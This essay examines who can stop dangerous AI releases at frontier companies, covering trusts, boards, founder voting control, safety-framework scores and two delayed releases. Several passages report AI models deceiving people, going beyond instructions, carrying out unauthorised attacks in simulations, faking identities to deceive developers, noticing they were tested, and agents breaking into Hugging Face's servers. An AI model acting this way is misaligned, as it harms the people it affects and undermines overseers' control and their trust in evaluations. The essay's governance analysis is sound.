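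An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that Anthropic had not published the trust's terms and that stockholders could apparently overrule the trust. Anthropic has since filed the trust agreement publicly, which answers only the first complaint. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. A similar alliance at OpenAI defeated the board in 2023 by threatening to leave, whereas one at Anthropic would have a legal way to overrule the trust.

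Outside shareholders would find it hard to defend Anthropic's trust. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that they can sue to enforce its terms only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep that stake until the case ends. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before Anthropic listed, that stake would be worth roughly $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the terms, but the founders are people the trust may need to resist.

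Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses directors but has only a limited role in decisions about individual models. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plan can go ahead. The board and the trust must both approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to the risks that other companies' models already pose.

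Requiring approval there is sensible, because a company under competitive pressure will want to believe the argument that "someone else will do it anyway". But if management also judges how heavily its case relies on that argument, it can influence whether the directors get a vote. Sharma asks who makes sure the company gets these approvals before it proceeds. Kevin Frazier, who directs a law programme on AI at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

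Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL in October 2026, named its members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's experience seems relevant because regulators decide whether a drug can go on sale. But neither is an AI researcher, so the committee probably depends on Anthropic's staff or outside experts to interpret technical tests.

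### SpaceX, Meta and Google

Musk held 85.1% of the votes at SpaceX when it filed to go public in May 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). His supervoting shares already let him elect most of the board, and SpaceX told investors that his majority of all votes would let him elect the rest.

Most boards can formally dismiss a founder, even if the founder could then replace the directors. SpaceX's directors appear to lack even that authority, as the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* explains. They could argue with Musk, resign or warn the public, but he could overrule them before long.

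Musk himself once gave a good argument against this arrangement. In early 2024, he wanted about 25% of the votes at his car company, Tesla, which he described as "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned" (*Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX*, 2026).

The same article reports that Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta and controls about 60% of its votes. Meta's directors may be able to dismiss him, but he could vote them out afterwards. Alphabet has supervoting shares too, but its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, didn't found the company. Google's founders could therefore restrain a manager they had hired. Musk and Zuckerberg don't face that check because they run the companies they control.

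### What the companies have promised in writing

These companies have all published safety frameworks, which describe how they intend to handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

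| What the framework describes | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A board committee that oversees risk | 90% | 25% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| An oversight body outside the board | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| How the company decides whether to go ahead | 75% | 75% | 10% | 75% | 50% or more |
| Risk governance as a whole | 35% | 49% | 16% | 15% | 12% |

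OpenAI scored 90% because its board can reverse a decision or order a different one. Naver, a South Korean internet company, also scored 90%, although its board or risk committee makes the final decision itself. The scores don't distinguish a board that must approve a release from one that must step in to stop it.

Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, which may not match what the companies do. Google could have strict internal procedures that it doesn't publish, and another company could ignore its own good procedures. The chief executive kept substantial discretion at most of the twelve companies. OpenAI's leaders, for example, can make a decision without the Safety Advisory Group.

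Breaking a published promise may also cost very little. California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so it took in $1 million about every eight minutes.

Anthropic has changed its arrangements since the assessment. Its score of 25% reflected the lack of a board risk committee, and it now has one. Its board and trust, which used to only receive risk reports, must now approve some of them. But the third version of its policy, which came out while Stelling and colleagues were writing, also dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic explained its reasons at length, which makes the change easier to judge.

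### Two decisions to hold back

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more likely than earlier ones to deceive and to go beyond its instructions to complete a task.

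The decision had a commercial cost. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI planned to keep improving the same underlying model, and released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights against theft. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had interpreted Anthropic's filing to mean that the company would not slow down on its own.

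Altman and Amodei both co-founded the companies they run, so these decisions are evidence that a founder-led company can accept a loss to be cautious. Anthropic did so after removing its commitment to pause unilaterally, which suggests that the presence or absence of a written promise is a poor guide to how a company will behave.

It is harder to tell what part the boards played. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage about the delay in which "We recently decided" is the only indication of who chose to require a higher standard. Jackson attributes the other decision to OpenAI and gives Jain's reasons, but doesn't mention the board or its safety committee. In either case, the directors may have demanded the decision, approved it, or only heard about it.

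The delay may also have been too small to matter much. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) welcomed the essay in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. The AI Futures Project, which published that response, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Both views can be right, because a delay that uses up much of a company's lead may give the world very little extra time.

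It is also easier to see when a company shows restraint than when it fails to. On the day OpenAI's cancellation became public, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models and created fake identities to deceive software developers. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so the results don't prove that OpenAI should have withheld it. But they show why one cancelled release doesn't establish that a company's judgement is sound.

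Neither case tests whether a board can stop a founder, because management wanted to hold back in both. Suppose management stops 70 of every 100 dangerous releases and a good board would stop another 15. Two stops picked at random would then have a 68% chance of both being management's. If the board stopped none, the chance would be 100%. Two stops by management are therefore only weak evidence that a board is ineffective.

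### Does an unused power count?

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a demanding test for claims about who controls an AI company. They define control as the practical ability to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and prevent or interrupt it while there is still time. They ask each company to publish four things:

- the person who owns the decision
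- the date when the arrangement came into force
- a number that someone else can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
- a stop that someone has used, or tested under independent observation

If nobody has used or tested a board's power to stop a dangerous decision, the company should say so, because it has not shown that the power works.

OpenAI's management has stopped a release and given reasons, but the public accounts don't identify who made the decision. The safety committee's power passes the test only if the committee has used or rehearsed it, and OpenAI has not disclosed any use or rehearsal.

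Anthropic's management has shown that it can delay training, and Amodei signed the explanation. The powers of the trust and the safety committee are still largely untested in public. It would be useful to know whether the board or the trust has ever sent back a risk report and, if so, what management did next.

Musk could override any attempt by SpaceX's directors to stop a decision, so a rehearsal could only test whether he would listen to them. Meta and Google have not yet said which directors, if any, could halt a release, so there is nothing specific to test.

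The demand for one named person favours founders, but a board could meet much of it by recording each director's vote and reasons.

Rosenbacke and colleagues' example of a rocket launch is less convincing. The head of each station can hold the launch by saying "no-go", which works when a hold lasts a day or two. But in the earlier example of a board of seven, giving each director a permanent veto would block 79% of good releases. A company could instead let any member of its safety committee pause a release for a week and require a majority to extend the pause.

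### Boards that never have to say no

An AI company's board, like the Israeli boards whose minutes researchers studied, may have influence that its votes don't show. If Altman expects the safety committee to reject a model, he has good reason to cancel it first. GPT-6.1 Astra could be an example. If so, a count of the committee's interventions would be zero, even though its power to reject the model had led Altman to cancel it.

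Rosenbacke and colleagues partly accept this. They say more stops don't necessarily mean better supervision, because frequent stops may mean that supervisors are alert or that too many bad plans reach them. They would rather count the decisions that changed after a challenge. That count would include plans management revised when a director objected, but it would still miss those dropped because management expected an objection.

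Deterrence also depends on how likely the chief executive thinks the board is to refuse. Suppose a chief executive gains 10 if a risky release goes ahead and loses 5 if the board blocks it. Proposing the release is worthwhile unless the chance of refusal is above two thirds. A chief executive who puts that chance at 50% will therefore propose it. If a rehearsal raised the estimate to 75%, the chief executive would drop the plan and the board would never have to vote on it.

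The collapse of Credit Suisse in 2023 is a warning against relying too much on unused powers. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the Swiss financial regulator had broad authority over the bank, used many of its powers and expressed concerns for years, but never took the strongest step available. This one failure shows that milder measures may not be enough, though it can't show how often unused powers deter trouble.

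An AI company could rehearse stopping a product without cancelling a real one. It could, without warning, give its safety committee a realistic set of alarming test results and measure how long the members took to meet, decide and get an order to the engineers. An outside observer could check whether the engineers had the means to carry out the order and whether they would have obeyed it without the chief executive's agreement.

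A company also has to be able to afford to stop. Sharma suggests that before a board approves a launch, it should ask the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay, including computing bills, promises to customers and staff pay. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its available money at $131 billion. Anthropic could probably survive a three-month delay to one model, since it would still be selling the others, but a long halt to all new models could put its ability to meet those commitments in doubt. If a board discovers that the company can't afford to stop only after the safety team warns of a danger, it will be under great pressure to approve the release.

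Sharma also wants companies to decide beforehand what happens to managers who bypass a safeguard. Without a penalty, a chief executive might release a model first and explain later, when the directors can no longer prevent all the harm.

### What outsiders cannot see

Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies don't have to publish much. Outsiders generally can't see what papers a safety committee received, how its members voted, or whether they had technical help. They also can't see the releases that a chief executive considered and dropped.

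AI companies make some of their most important decisions long before a release. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers came from OpenAI's internal training and testing, so the power to halt releases would not have prevented the break-in. The safety committee can also order changes to procedures, but it would have needed to know that something was wrong.

According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A board that relied on their reports could hardly have acted sooner. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want each company to publish how long it takes to build a new model and how long an independent team takes to check it. They warn that these figures don't measure safety, since a short review can be better than a long one. But if companies build models faster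 while checks take as long as before, directors will have to make more decisions before the checks are complete.
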